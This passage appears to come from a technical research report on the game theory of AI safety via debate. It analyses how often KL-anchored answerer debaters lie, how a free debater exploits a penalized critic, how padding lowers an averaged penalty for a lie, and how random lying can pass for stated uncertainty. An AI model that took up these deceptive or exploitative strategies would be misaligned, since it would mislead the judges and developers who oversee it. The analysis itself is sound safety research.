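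In the challenge game with c = 1 and 2% references, if both penalties are positive, then either the answerer lies more than 25% of the time and the critic challenges between 2% and 25% of answers, or the answerer lies between 2% and 25% of the time and the critic challenges less than 2%. So whenever the answerer lies less than 25% of the time, the critic challenges less often than its reference does, and the low rate of lying is due entirely to the answerer's reference.

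### Opponents whose penalties are unknown

A debater may also not know how constrained its opponent is. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, treat each player's responsiveness (our 1/τ) as private information drawn from a distribution that everyone knows. They prove that an equilibrium exists. It reduces to the ordinary logit equilibrium if everyone has the same responsiveness.

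Penalizing most answerers may therefore not reduce the average lying rate. Suppose the critic has τ = 0.1 and c = 0, and nine in ten answerers are penalized for deviating from the 2% reference, while the tenth is free. The critic can't tell them apart, so it responds only to the average lying rate. In equilibrium it challenges a third of the time. Lying and honesty then have the same payoff, so the penalized answerers lie 2% of the time, whatever the size of their penalties. The average must still be 10.7% for the critic to challenge that often, so the free answerers lie 89% of the time. The average is the same as if no answerers were penalized. It falls only when there are too few free answerers to make up the difference. If one in twenty is free and the rest have τ = 0.1, the free answerers always lie. The critic then challenges only 30% of answers, so lying has a slightly higher payoff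 than honesty, and the penalized answerers lie 5.4% of the time. The average is still 10.1%.

Rogers and colleagues also consider players who underestimate how responsive others are. In the limit where everyone except a group who play at random responds perfectly to such beliefs, their model becomes the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player thinks a few steps ahead and assumes the others think fewer steps. They ran 17 matrix games with 74 students and found significant evidence that responsiveness differs between people, and evidence of underestimation in some games. In most games the competing models fit about equally well.

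Earlier work also gives evidence that players differ. Under the logit rule, doubling all payoffs should make play more precise. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey, 1999) found little support for this in games with a single mixed equilibrium, and a model with heterogeneous players fit the data significantly better. According to Rogers and colleagues, players in that model differ in responsiveness, but each believes that everyone else is like itself.

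A critic who wrongly assumes that the answerer is as constrained as it is would do badly. At τ = 0.5 and c = 0, this critic expects the answerer to lie 11% of the time and challenges 3.7% of answers. If the answerer is actually unconstrained, it lies every time and earns 0.89 per answer. Training against the real opponent would correct the critic's mistake, but the mistake would return if the developer trained the pair together and later swapped in a less constrained answerer.

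### Exploiting a penalized opponent

A free answerer trained against an anchored critic learns to exploit the critic's penalty. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) studies this situation with a uniform reference and distinguishes two solutions.

In a quantal Nash equilibrium, the free player's strategy is a best reply to the noisy player's behavior. With a non-uniform reference, this is the one-sided anchored equilibrium in the table above. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the free player commits to the strategy that earns the most, given how the noisy player will respond to it. Committing first changes what a player can earn against a noisy opponent, but it makes no difference between two perfectly rational players in a zero-sum game.

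We calculated the best commitment for the free answerer in both versions of the challenge game.

| Game | Solution | Answerer lies | Critic challenges | Answerer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0, critic's τ = 0.1 | Quantal Nash | 10.7% | 33% | 0 |
| c = 0, critic's τ = 0.1 | Quantal Stackelberg | 6.4% | 12% | 0.04 |
| c = 1, critic's τ = 0.2 | Quantal Nash | 39% | 25% | 0.25 |
| c = 1, critic's τ = 0.2 | Quantal Stackelberg | 33% | 10% | 0.30 |

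The committed answerer gets a higher payoff by lying less often, which keeps the critic lenient. At c = 1, the lies that the critic accepts rise slightly, from 29% to 30% of answers. A low lying rate is therefore weak evidence that the answerer isn't exploiting the critic. Ordinary self-play wouldn't teach this strategy, because each debater responds to the opponent's current policy and ignores how the opponent will react. An answerer that could predict the critic's reaction might still find it.

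The payoff bound from the start of this section also holds when the opponent commits to a strategy first, because it assumes only that the penalized player replies optimally given its penalty. At c = 0, the critic's Nash strategy nearest its reference is 0.68 nats away, so at τ_B = 0.1 the answerer can earn at most 0.068, whatever it commits to. In prover-estimator debate, the prover commits first, so penalizing only the estimator would give the prover a limited advantage of this kind.

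Milec and colleagues prove that the quantal Nash strategy can do worse than a plain Nash strategy against a noisy opponent. They also show that the best commitment sometimes uses a strictly dominated action, which helps only through its effect on the opponent. Finding the best commitment is NP-hard in games with several moves and hidden information, even zero-sum ones, but this is a worst-case result, so it gives little assurance that a trained debater won't find a good commitment.

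Exploiting an opponent also makes a strategy easier to exploit. In a version of Goofspiel with almost 100 million possible histories, Milec and colleagues measured how much each strategy won from a noisy opponent beyond the value of the game, and how much a perfect opponent could win from it. A near-Nash strategy gained 1.19 and could lose 0.12. An approximate quantal Nash strategy gained about twice as much, 2.36, but could lose more than thirty times as much, 4.05. Training against an opponent that replied noisily on some iterations and perfectly on the others produced a strategy that gained 2.41 and could lose 3.85.

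The free answerer at c = 1 is in the same position. It earns 0.25 against the anchored critic, but its payoff falls to −0.17 if the developer removes the critic's penalty and trains the critic further while the answerer stays fixed.

A noisy opponent also helps the player who commits in other settings. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) models a defender who commits to a strategy and an attacker who responds by the logit rule. The defender's best result approaches the ordinary Stackelberg result as the attacker becomes more precise, and is better than it when the attacker is nearly random.

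Some designers use the asymmetry deliberately. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Diplomacy program whose planner assumes that every player is anchored to human play, with penalty strengths drawn from a distribution. The program then chooses its own moves with a penalty at the low end, as if the other players didn't know how weakly anchored it is. The designers wanted it to respond well to human play and still win. An answerer set up the same way against a human-like critic would lie whenever the critic's habits gave lying an advantage.

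## Penalties on each decision and penalties on the whole argument

In most of the examples so far, each debater makes a single choice. In a real debate, a debater speaks, hears a reply and speaks again. Game theorists call this an extensive-form game and draw it as a tree. A decision point is a position in the tree where a player must move, and positions the player can't tell apart count as one decision point. A policy gives a probability to every move at every decision point.

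In such a game, a developer can penalize each statement or the argument as a whole for straying from the reference. The two methods can lead to very different equilibria even when the total penalty is the same.

### The chain rule

Let D(h) be the KL divergence of the debater's policy from its reference at decision point h. The probability of a whole debate is the product of the probabilities of its moves. If we divide its probability under the debater's policy by its probability under the reference, the opponent's moves cancel, because the opponent plays the same way in both cases. The logarithm of what remains is a sum with one term per statement. Averaging over debates gives the chain rule:

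KL(whole argument) = Σ P(h)·D(h), summed over the debater's decision points,

where P(h) is the probability that the debate reaches h. For example, a debater who lies in half of its statements, with a reference that lies in a tenth of them, strays by 0.51 nats per statement and by 5.1 nats over ten statements.

Splitting the penalty into steps therefore leaves the total unchanged, but it matters whether a debater choosing its first statement considers the penalties that statement will bring later.

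### Three ways to place the penalty

The first option is to treat the whole game as one choice among plans. A plan lists the player's move at every decision point that its own earlier moves leave open. The anchored player picks a plan using the exponential tilt from the second section. With a uniform reference, the result is the normal-form quantal response equilibrium.

There are usually too many plans to list. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, wanted to infer a game's payoffs from observed play and needed a way to solve it quickly. In one-card poker, each player has 2²⁶ plans, or about 67 million. They proved that a penalty called dilated entropy gives exactly the same play as the logit choice over plans. With a reference μ, it becomes

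Σ r(h)·D(h),

where r(h) is the probability that the player's own moves lead to h. This differs from the chain rule because r(h) ignores how likely the opponent is to let the game get there.

We compute a player's reply by working backward from the last decisions. Each decision point is worth τ·log Z, the payoff left after its penalty, and we use this value to compute the choice before it. *Bandit Linear Optimization for Sequential Decision Making and Extensive-Form Games* (2021) credits Hoda and colleagues with bringing dilated entropy to such games and notes that one pass through the decision points is enough to compute the reply. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) rewrites the penalty as a weighted sum of ordinary entropy terms, which gives a smooth system of equations.

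A uniform reference over plans gives more weight to openings that can be continued in more ways. If an honest opening ends the argument and a lie can be continued in ten ways, ten of the eleven plans begin with the lie. A reference defined at each decision avoids this bias.

In the agent form, each decision point acts like a separate player. It maximizes the expected payoff of the game minus its own penalty τ·D(h), and ignores the penalties at other decision points. The fifth section described this version, which comes from *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*. Its predictions matched some experimental findings by Schotter and colleagues on games that differ only in how the moves are laid out. It could also explain behaviour that researchers had earlier attributed to altruism in the centipede game, where two players take turns either ending the game or passing. These results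 are some evidence that people choose one step at a time, but they don't establish which form suits a trained debater.

The third option is to write the penalty into the rewards, as regularized Nash dynamics does, so that one player's penalty is the other's gain. Early decisions then account for both players' later penalties. Sokota and colleagues call the result a MiniMaxEnt equilibrium when the reference is uniform.

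| Form | Weight of the penalty at a decision point | Later penalties that affect an earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | Probability that the player's own moves lead there | The player's own |
| Agent form | Full weight, for that decision only | None |
| In the rewards | Probability that the game gets there | Both players' |

In training, the difference can depend only on how the code computes action values. Sokota and colleagues show that the same update at each decision has the agent form as its fixed point if the action values include only the game's payoffs, and the MiniMaxEnt equilibrium if they also include later penalties.

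### A lie that needs support later

Suppose a debater opens honestly or with a lie and then chooses the rest of its argument, with no reply in between. A win earns 1 and a loss earns 0. The reference opens with a lie 10% of the time. It wins 50% of the time after an honest opening and 1% of the time after a lie. After either opening, whether it wins depends only on how it continues. The figures here and in the rest of this section are our own arithmetic.

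At τ = 0.1, an anchored debater strongly favours the winning continuations. It wins 99.6% of the time after a lie and almost always after an honest opening. But winning that often after a lie requires it to diverge from the reference by 4.6 nats, which incurs a penalty of 0.46, compared with only 0.07 after an honest opening.

In the agent form, the debater ignores both penalties when choosing an opening. They compare a 99.6% chance of winning after a lie with a nearly 100% chance after an honest opening. The difference is 0.004, so they still open with a lie 9.6% of the time. If the penalty covers the whole argument, a lie is worth 0.54 and an honest opening 0.93. The odds of lying are then (1/9)·exp(−3.9), so the debater lies 0.2% of the time.

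| Penalty strength τ | Lying rate, whole argument | Lying rate, agent form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 10% |

In the agent form, lying falls at first and then returns to the reference's rate as the penalty weakens. Once the debater can win from either opening, the two openings are equally good, so the debater chooses between them at the reference's rates. With the whole-argument penalty, the rate of lying approaches the share of lies among the reference's winning arguments. The reference wins in 45.1% of all cases and both lies and wins in 0.1%, so that share is 0.2%.

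Writing the penalty into the rewards gives the same lying rates here as penalizing the whole argument, because the opponent makes no moves. All three forms of the penalty would give the same lying rate, about 0.08%, if chance in the judging rather than the debater's wording decided who won, because the debater would then have no reason to depart from the reference policy later.

### When the reference continues the lie

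The whole-argument penalty discourages the opening lie only because the reference is bad at defending it. A language model may fluently elaborate a false claim it has just made, since it learned to write text that fits what came before. The later steps then add little to the penalty.

If the reference wins 30% of its arguments after a lie instead of 1%, the lying rate under the whole-argument penalty at τ = 0.1 is 6.3%. If the reference wins 50%, the rate is 10%, the same as the reference's. If it wins 70%, because its lies are more persuasive than its honest arguments, the rate rises to 13%, while in the agent form it stays at 10%. Penalizing later divergence can therefore also increase lying.

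A reference that retracts its false claims would increase the penalty for lying. Suppose that after a lie, the reference retracts the claim with probability 0.9 at each of the next three statements. A debater who sticks to the lie then diverges from the reference by another 6.9 nats, which adds 0.69 to the penalty at τ = 0.1. So a developer who wants the penalty to deter lies should test both how often the reference lies and what it does afterwards.

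### When the opponent replies

The forms also differ in how they treat an opponent's reply. An example is the fifth section's version of the challenge game, in which the critic can recognize a lie, with both references at 2% and τ = 0.5.

| Form | Critic challenges a lie | Answerer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Agent form | 89% | 0.07% |
| In the rewards | 89% | 1.6% |

The critic's rates are the same as in the fifth section. It challenges most lies only if it weighs the penalty after seeing a lie.

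The two low rates of lying differ because the third form also adds the critic's penalty to the answerer's payoff, which in effect rewards the answerer for provoking a reply that the critic's reference rarely gives. When the answerer lies, the critic moves 3.1 nats from its reference, which adds 1.57 to the answerer's payoff. The answerer loses 1.67 in the game itself by lying, so its net loss is only 0.10. At τ = 0.1 the reward no longer matters much, and the answerer almost never lies.

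If a developer penalized the critic without crediting the answerer, the lying rate would fall back to 0.07%, but the penalized game would no longer be zero-sum. Sokota and colleagues tested both versions with an entropy bonus and a gradually weakening penalty, and play approached Nash equilibrium in small games either way.

### Long arguments

A small chance of lying at each decision adds up. If a debater lies with probability 1% at each of 50 decisions, the chance of at least one lie is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. Over 500 decisions it is 99%.

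An anchored debater whose reference behaves this way must deviate from it to stay honest. A fully honest argument is 0.5 nats from the reference after 50 decisions and 5 nats after 500, so at τ = 0.1 the penalties are 0.05 and 0.5. Suppose any lie lowers an argument's chance of winning by 0.2. With the whole-argument penalty, 8% of 50-decision arguments contain a lie, but 95% of 500-decision arguments do, because the 0.5 penalty for full honesty exceeds the 0.2 gain. The agent form does only a little better, at about 7% and just over 80%. A developer should therefore measure the reference's lying rate over whole debates of realistic length, since a reference that rarely lies in any one statement may still lie in nearly every debate.

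The whole-plan penalty does limit how far a long argument can drift from the reference. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* proves that the two players' total divergence from their references is at most ε/τ, where ε is the exploitability of the reference pair, because neither anchored player can gain by returning to its reference. With ε = 0.04 and τ = 0.1, the total divergence is at most 0.4 nats, however many decisions there are. If a debater's reference lies in 1% of its statements, this limit also rules out complete honesty over 50 decisions, which would require a divergence of 0.5 nats. At least 2% of the debater's arguments must still contain a lie.

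### Summed and averaged token penalties

A language model writes one token at a time, so each token is a decision. By the chain rule, the token penalties add up to the penalty on the whole answer. A developer might instead divide the sum by the number of tokens, so that long answers don't automatically get larger penalties.

If all answers have T tokens, averaging the penalty over tokens is the same as dividing τ by T. A coefficient of 10 on the average equals a summed penalty with τ = 0.1 for answers of 100 tokens, but τ = 0.01 for answers of 1,000. Suppose the judge slightly favours lies (g = −0.01) and the reference policy lies 10% of the time. With the summed penalty at τ = 0.1, the debater lies 11% of the time at any length. With the averaged penalty, it lies 10% of the time at 10 tokens, 11% at 100, 23% at 1,000 and nearly 100% at 10,000. If the judge slightly favours honesty instead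 (g = 0.01), averaging reduces lying in long answers, to 3.9% at 1,000 tokens.

When the debater chooses the length of its answer, averaging the penalty over tokens lets it reduce the penalty for a lie by adding padding. A lie that the reference tells 1% of the time contributes 4.6 nats. The summed penalty at τ = 0.1 is 0.46 however long the answer is. If the other tokens follow the reference, the averaged penalty is 0.46 for a 100-token answer but 0.046 for a 1,000-token answer.

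Summing has a drawback too. An honest answer of 1,000 tokens that diverges by 0.005 nats at each token, perhaps only in style, has a penalty of 0.5, more than the penalty on the lie. Neither method distinguishes a change of style from a change in what the debater claims.

### Which forms have convergence proofs

The whole-plan penalty has the strongest guarantee. The proof for magnetic mirror descent in the sixth section covers it when both players use dilated entropy. Ling and colleagues' Newton method computes the same equilibrium but needs the payoffs of the entire tree.

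These guarantees are hard to use in training because they rely on counterfactual values, which multiply the payoff of a move by the probability that the opponent and chance allow the game to reach it. Methods that estimate these values from sampled games often divide by the probability of the sampled moves, which can make the estimates huge. Other methods avoid the division by exploring much more of the game tree at every step. In Stratego, that would mean visiting more than 10²⁰⁰ decision points per iteration, compared with at most 4,000 when following one game from start to finish.

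*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proved the first guarantee for a policy-gradient method that learns from ordinary sampled games. The method uses a new penalty that depends on both players' strategies. Each player must explore a little at every decision point, and early decisions must change more slowly than later ones so that the later ones can adjust. The guarantee is weaker than last-iterate convergence because it ensures only that at least one of the policies produced during training is close to the penalized equilibrium, and the developer would still have to find out which.

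The seventh section's proof for penalties written into the rewards assumes infinitely small steps. Sokota and colleagues found that magnetic mirror descent with finite steps also approached the MiniMaxEnt equilibrium in four small games. The approach was roughly exponential over long runs, though not at every step.

They had no proof for the agent form, but the policies converged to exact solutions from Gambit, a game theory program, in all four games at every penalty strength tried, though again unevenly. The uniqueness argument from the second section doesn't cover the agent form either, because a player's decision points ignore each other's penalties and so don't maximize a common quantity. If the players move in turn and see everything, working backward from the end of the game proves uniqueness. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*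 (2026) calculated a quantal response equilibrium this way for a small counting game, and its learning algorithm, which combines KL and entropy penalties, converged to it.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* reports that recent work has extended convergence guarantees to policies that choose separately at each decision point, including when the reference moves or the penalty weakens. Holeček and Lisý, by contrast, knew of no such results for magnetic mirror descent. Such convergence proofs apply to policies that can set the probabilities at each decision freely, but a neural network uses the same weights for every decision, so training it to change one statement can change many others.

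## Mixing between answers as stated uncertainty or as random lying

Suppose a debater faces the same question in many debates and answers X in 70% of them and Y in the other 30%. It may be 70% sure of X and answer in proportion to its confidence, or it may know that X is right and lie 30% of the time. The answer frequencies are the same in both cases, so the KL divergence from any given reference, and therefore the penalty, is the same too. An anchored debater almost always mixes, because it gives some probability to every action in its reference's support. In the earlier sections we could call each false answer a lie only because the debaters in those games knew the truth.

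### What a mixed strategy can mean

Game theorists interpret mixed strategies in several ways. The oldest interpretation is that the player randomizes on purpose to be unpredictable. Under this reading, the answerer in the challenge game with c = 1 would toss two coins before each answer and lie if both came up heads. It knows the truth every time, so each false answer is a lie. This reading also assumes that the player can randomize at the rate it wants, which is a skill. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models on drawing samples from specified distributions and argues that fine-tuning can teach them to do it.

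John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that the players don't need to randomize. He added a small private shock to each player's payoffs, like the shocks behind the logit rule in the second section. Each player then has a single best action for almost every shock, and in almost all games the frequencies of their actions approach the mixed equilibrium as the shocks shrink. For example, suppose the answerer's payoff from lying and the critic's payoff from challenging in the challenge game each get a random shock between −0.1 and 0.1, and each player knows only its own. By our arithmetic, the answerer then lies whenever its shock is above 0.052, which happens on 24% of questions, so anyone who knew its shock could predict every lie.

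Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger argued in 1995 that a player's mix can describe what the other player believes that player will do. They proved that if two players know each other's payoffs and beliefs, and know that both are rational, those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. For example, the answerer might always be honest about physics and always lie about its own training. The 25% would then be the estimate of a critic who can't tell the two kinds of question apart. A developer who sorted the questions by topic would find no mixing.

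All three readings explain why a player who knows the truth might still vary its answers. Y is not a sincere guess in any of them, so we have to add uncertainty about the truth to the game.

### Why a win-or-lose reward doesn't produce calibrated mixing

Suppose a debater in the two-answer game believes that X is right with probability p. If it argues X against an opponent who argues Y, it wins with probability ½ + g if X is right and ½ − g if Y is right, so its expected probability of winning is ½ + g(2p − 1). If it argues Y against an opponent who argues X, that probability is ½ − g(2p − 1). If both argue the same answer, it is ½. The debater's expected probability of winning is therefore g(2p − 1) higher when it argues X than when it argues Y, whichever answer the opponent argues.

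So if the margin is positive and p is above one half, the debater should always argue X. At p = 0.7, it is right 70% of the time. If it argued X in 70% of debates and Y in 30%, it would be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and it would win less often. If both debaters hold the same belief, the judge never hears a case for Y, although Y is right on 30% of such questions.

A mix can still appear if the evidence changes from one debate to the next. Suppose the debater starts with no opinion and gets a fresh clue in each debate that points to the right answer 70% of the time. If it always argues for the answer the clue points to, it will argue X in 70% of debates when X is right, and it will be sincere every time.

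A debater who expects to lose has a different reason to vary its answers. Irving and colleagues point out that a Go player who is behind starts a large fight, which lowers the expected score but raises the chance of winning. A losing debater might likewise look for a subtle true argument, or it might gamble on a lie. They suggest that the judge could award a score between −1 and 1 instead of a win or a loss, so that a gamble that lowers the expected score would no longer help the debater, though this would require more information from the judge.

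Anchoring restores some mixing, but in the wrong proportions. Suppose the reference is calibrated, giving an answer 70% of the time when that answer has a 70% chance of being right. With g = 0.1, X earns 0.04 more than Y. At τ = 0.1, the odds of X rise from 7/3 to (7/3)·exp(0.4) ≈ 3.5, so the debater argues X 78% of the time. This makes it look more certain than it is, since it has learned nothing new about the question.

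### The exponential tilt as Bayes' rule

By Bayes' rule, the odds of X against Y after new evidence are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if X is right divided by its probability if Y is right. The exponential tilt has the same form, with the reference's odds as the prior odds and exp([Q(X) − Q(Y)]/τ) in place of the likelihood ratio.

If the reference is calibrated, the anchored mix is therefore calibrated only when

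[Q(X) − Q(Y)]/τ = log(likelihood ratio of the new evidence).

Suppose the judge turns out during training to lean toward X on this question, so that a debater arguing X beats one arguing Y 60% of the time. The payoff difference between arguing X and arguing Y is then 0.1. At τ = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of X by e, and the 70/30 mix becomes 86/14. Whether 86% is the right confidence depends on how strongly the judge's leaning is correlated with the truth. If judges lean toward the right answer on a fraction r of such questions, the leaning gives a likelihood ratio of r/(1 − r) in favor of X.

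| How often the judge leans toward the right answer | Likelihood ratio | Calibrated share for X | τ that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | 61% | none |
| 50% | 1 | 70% | infinitely large |
| 60% | 1.5 | 78% | 0.25 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 86% | 0.1 |
| 90% | 9 | 95% | 0.046 |

τ = 0.1 gives the calibrated answer only if the judge is right on 73% of such questions. If the judge is usually wrong, its leaning toward X is a reason to doubt X, but every positive τ moves the debater toward X.

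Calibration also depends on the size of the judge's margin. If two judges are right equally often, a calibrated debater should mix the same way with both. But if one judge leans toward X by 0.1 and the other by 0.2, a debater at τ = 0.1 argues X about 86% of the time with the first and about 95% with the second. A single τ would be calibrated on every question only if each margin were proportional to the logarithm of the evidence behind it, and a win-or-lose reward doesn't ensure that.

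With a moving reference, the same evidence is also counted repeatedly. In regularized Nash dynamics at τ = 0.1, the judge's lean multiplies the odds of arguing X by e at every update, so after five updates the debater argues X 99.7% of the time. A Bayesian who saw the evidence once would multiply the odds by e only once.

### Questioning independent copies

One way to investigate a mix is to ask several copies of the debater the same question without letting them communicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate includes this in the rules as cross-examination, where the debaters and the verifier may all question independent copies of either debater. With a language model, it is enough to delete the earlier messages from the context and ask again. Cross-examination is meant to make lying harder, because the copies must agree without seeing each other's answers.

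Cross-examination also reduces the verifier's work. Without it, the two debaters have to narrow down a long computation by halving it. One gives the computation's state at its midpoint, the other chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat until a single step is left. The verifier's reading time grows with the memory the computation uses. With cross-examination, one debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the verifier checks only that place. Any problem solvable in polynomial time can then be debated with a fixed number of human judgments.

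These results assume that each step has one correct outcome, so two honest copies always agree. When the answer is uncertain, honest copies may disagree. Two copies of a debater who answers X 70% of the time contradict each other in 42% of cases, and ten copies all agree less than 3% of the time, whether the debater is uncertain or lying at random. A debater who always lies never contradicts itself, and neither does one who lies for reasons that all its copies share, as in Harsanyi's version. Contradictions therefore show that a debater is mixing, but not whether it is lying. If the developer penalizes them, the debater has reason to settle on one answer, which may be the false one.

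Questions with known answers give a better test. The developer can collect questions on which the debater's answers split about 70/30 and check whether its more common answer to each is correct. If the mix is a calibrated report of uncertainty, the more common answer is right on about 70% of the questions. If the debater knows the truth and lies three times in ten, the more common answer is right on all of them. With 20 such questions, a calibrated debater's more common answers would all be right about once in 1,250 attempts.

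However, the test assumes that an uncertain debater's mix is calibrated, and the evidence below gives little reason to expect that. A debater who recognizes questions with known answers could also behave differently on them. Irving and colleagues suggest another approach, giving each debater access to the other's activations. They think this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, even if the lies remained hard to refute. This assumes that one network can read another's activations well enough to distinguish lying from uncertainty.

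### Probabilities as moves

A debater who could state its uncertainty wouldn't need to express it by varying its answers. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposes that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the vacation example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob could beat her only by showing an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. The risk is that the best strategy becomes arguing that nobody can know anything. Irving and colleagues note that a developer could see if debaters admitted ignorance too often, but might not notice if they failed to admit it when they should.

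For arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, they propose that debaters state their confidence in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. They caution that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so the proposal would need experiments.

They left open the problem that, in a simulation with random steps, a dishonest debater could choose every random outcome so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this in the protocol from the fifth section, where one debater states the probability that the next bit of a computation is 1 and the other can challenge it. The two debaters then draw the bit together. Each asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep the fractional part.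 If the result is at most the stated probability, the bit is 1. As long as one of the numbers is truly random, neither debater controls the result. Under such a rule, a debater who says "70% X" doesn't choose when Y comes up, so the debater isn't lying when it does.

One example of a challenge comes from a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The first debater says that a rater would find a serious flaw in a certain study with probability ¾. If the opponent objects, the question goes to human raters, and the first debater wins if the fraction who see the flaw is close enough to ¾. This tests whether the debater predicted the raters' judgments, not whether the study is flawed. A debater who is certain that the study is flawed must still say ¾ if a quarter of the raters would miss the flaw.

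The theorem's constants are also far from practical. Even if a small change in the raters' answers can change the final result by no more than the same amount, the verifier must draw about 20 million samples to settle one challenge. Holland and colleagues showed that a debater can shift its statements slightly within the permitted tolerance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose later prover-estimator debate also uses probabilities as moves, recommend explicit estimates of uncertainty, among other features, for future protocols.

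If the truth eventually comes out, the developer can use a proper scoring rule, under which a player gets the best score on average by stating its real belief. One such rule sets a debater's loss to the squared difference between its stated probability of X and the outcome, which is 1 if X is right and 0 if not. A debater who is 70% sure loses 0.21 on average if it says 70%, 0.236 if it says 86% and 0.3 if it says 100%. A debater who knows that X is right loses nothing by saying 100% but 0.09 by saying 70%, so it no longer gains by feigning doubt. Setting each debater's payoff to its opponent's loss minus its own keeps the game zero-sum and leaves both debaters' incentives unchanged.

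However, the result depends on what the rule scores. If the judge's verdict stands in for the truth, the debater does best by predicting the judge. *Position* (2026) proposes training a model to predict its own accuracy on a question before answering, and scoring the prediction against its accuracy over repeated samples. A random liar that is right 70% of the time passes this test perfectly by predicting 70%. To make the liar's knowledge count, the rule has to score the probability that X is true, not the probability that the debater will answer correctly.

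### How well language models' answers match their accuracy

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by the probability it assigns to an answer, by how often it gives that answer in repeated samples, or by the confidence it states in words. They usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that this figure can mislead, because a model that states its average accuracy as its confidence on every question looks calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

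Language models can assign their answers probabilities that are far too high. According to *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model gave its chosen answer a probability above 0.99 on 68.9% of the English questions and was right on 65.6% of those. On the Arabic questions, it did so 54.6% of the time and was right on 52.0% of them. Dividing the model's log-probabilities by a single constant, called a temperature, removed most of the calibration error. For English the constant was 8.7, which would turn odds of 99 to 1 between two answers into 1.7 to 1.

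Repeated sampling can do better when the model reasons before answering. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared vision-language models with and without reasoning on 16 pairs of model and dataset. Reasoning improved the calibration of sampled answer frequencies in all 16 pairs, but usually made the assigned probabilities worse. For one small model on visual mathematics questions, the calibration error of sampled answers fell from 0.52 to 0.27, which still left its frequencies off by about 27 percentage points on average.

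*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in mathematics, answers that a model rarely samples are almost always wrong and answers that it samples very often are almost always right. In the middle range, which matters most for a 70/30 mix, a wrong answer was about as likely as a right one to appear at a given frequency. The likelihood ratio there is near 1, so an answer's frequency is almost no evidence of whether the answer is right, and it doesn't show whether the model is lying.

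Stated confidence has its own distortions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average in their favoured answer. They were overconfident on logical reasoning but underconfident on some easy questions about life expectancy, where they stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92% of the time. Models without a reasoning step gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence tends to bunch around a few values even after reinforcement learning meant to improve it. When models got extra training before the reinforcement learning, the values were more spread out and the error was lower.

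More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that when models got a question wrong at every level of reasoning, they became more confident in their wrong answers as they reasoned longer. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini, an early reasoning model, and by 2 for a Claude model.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the user supplied them and up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. A developer could show a debater its own answer as if someone else had written it and ask how likely it is to be right. A large drop in confidence would suggest that the debater had been defending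 its answer rather than reporting what it believed.

None of these experiments involved debate or measured deliberate lying, and several used small models. They still matter for anchoring, because a reference built from such a model would carry its miscalibration into the equilibrium. Suppose the reference states about 88% confidence, give or take five points, and a debater who is actually 70% sure earns the squared-error score above. We calculate that the debater still states about 87% at τ = 0.1, and states 73% only when τ falls to 0.001.

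If the reference policy gives a wrong answer in 99% of its samples, then at τ = 0.1 the right answer has to win 96% of debates against the wrong one for the debater to give it half the time.

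## Equilibrium search near human play and near a language model's answers

Most experiments in the earlier sections used a uniform reference policy, which contains no knowledge of the game. Jacob and colleagues instead used an imitation policy, a network trained to predict the next move in records of human games. It predicts human moves well but plays worse than the people it imitates. Programs trained by self-play are much stronger, but people often can't understand their moves. Jacob and colleagues wanted play that was both strong and humanlike, so they searched for better moves with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation policy.

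### piKL-Hedge step by step

Their algorithm for games with simultaneous moves is called piKL-Hedge. The papers write λ for the penalty strength τ. Each player repeats these steps:

1. For each of its actions, average the payoff that the action would have earned against the opponents' moves so far.
2. Add τ times the logarithm of the action's reference probability.
3. Divide the result by τ + 1/(ηt), where t is the number of rounds so far and η is a step size.
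4. Exponentiate, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is the new policy.
5. Draw a move from it, see what the opponents drew, and return to step 1.

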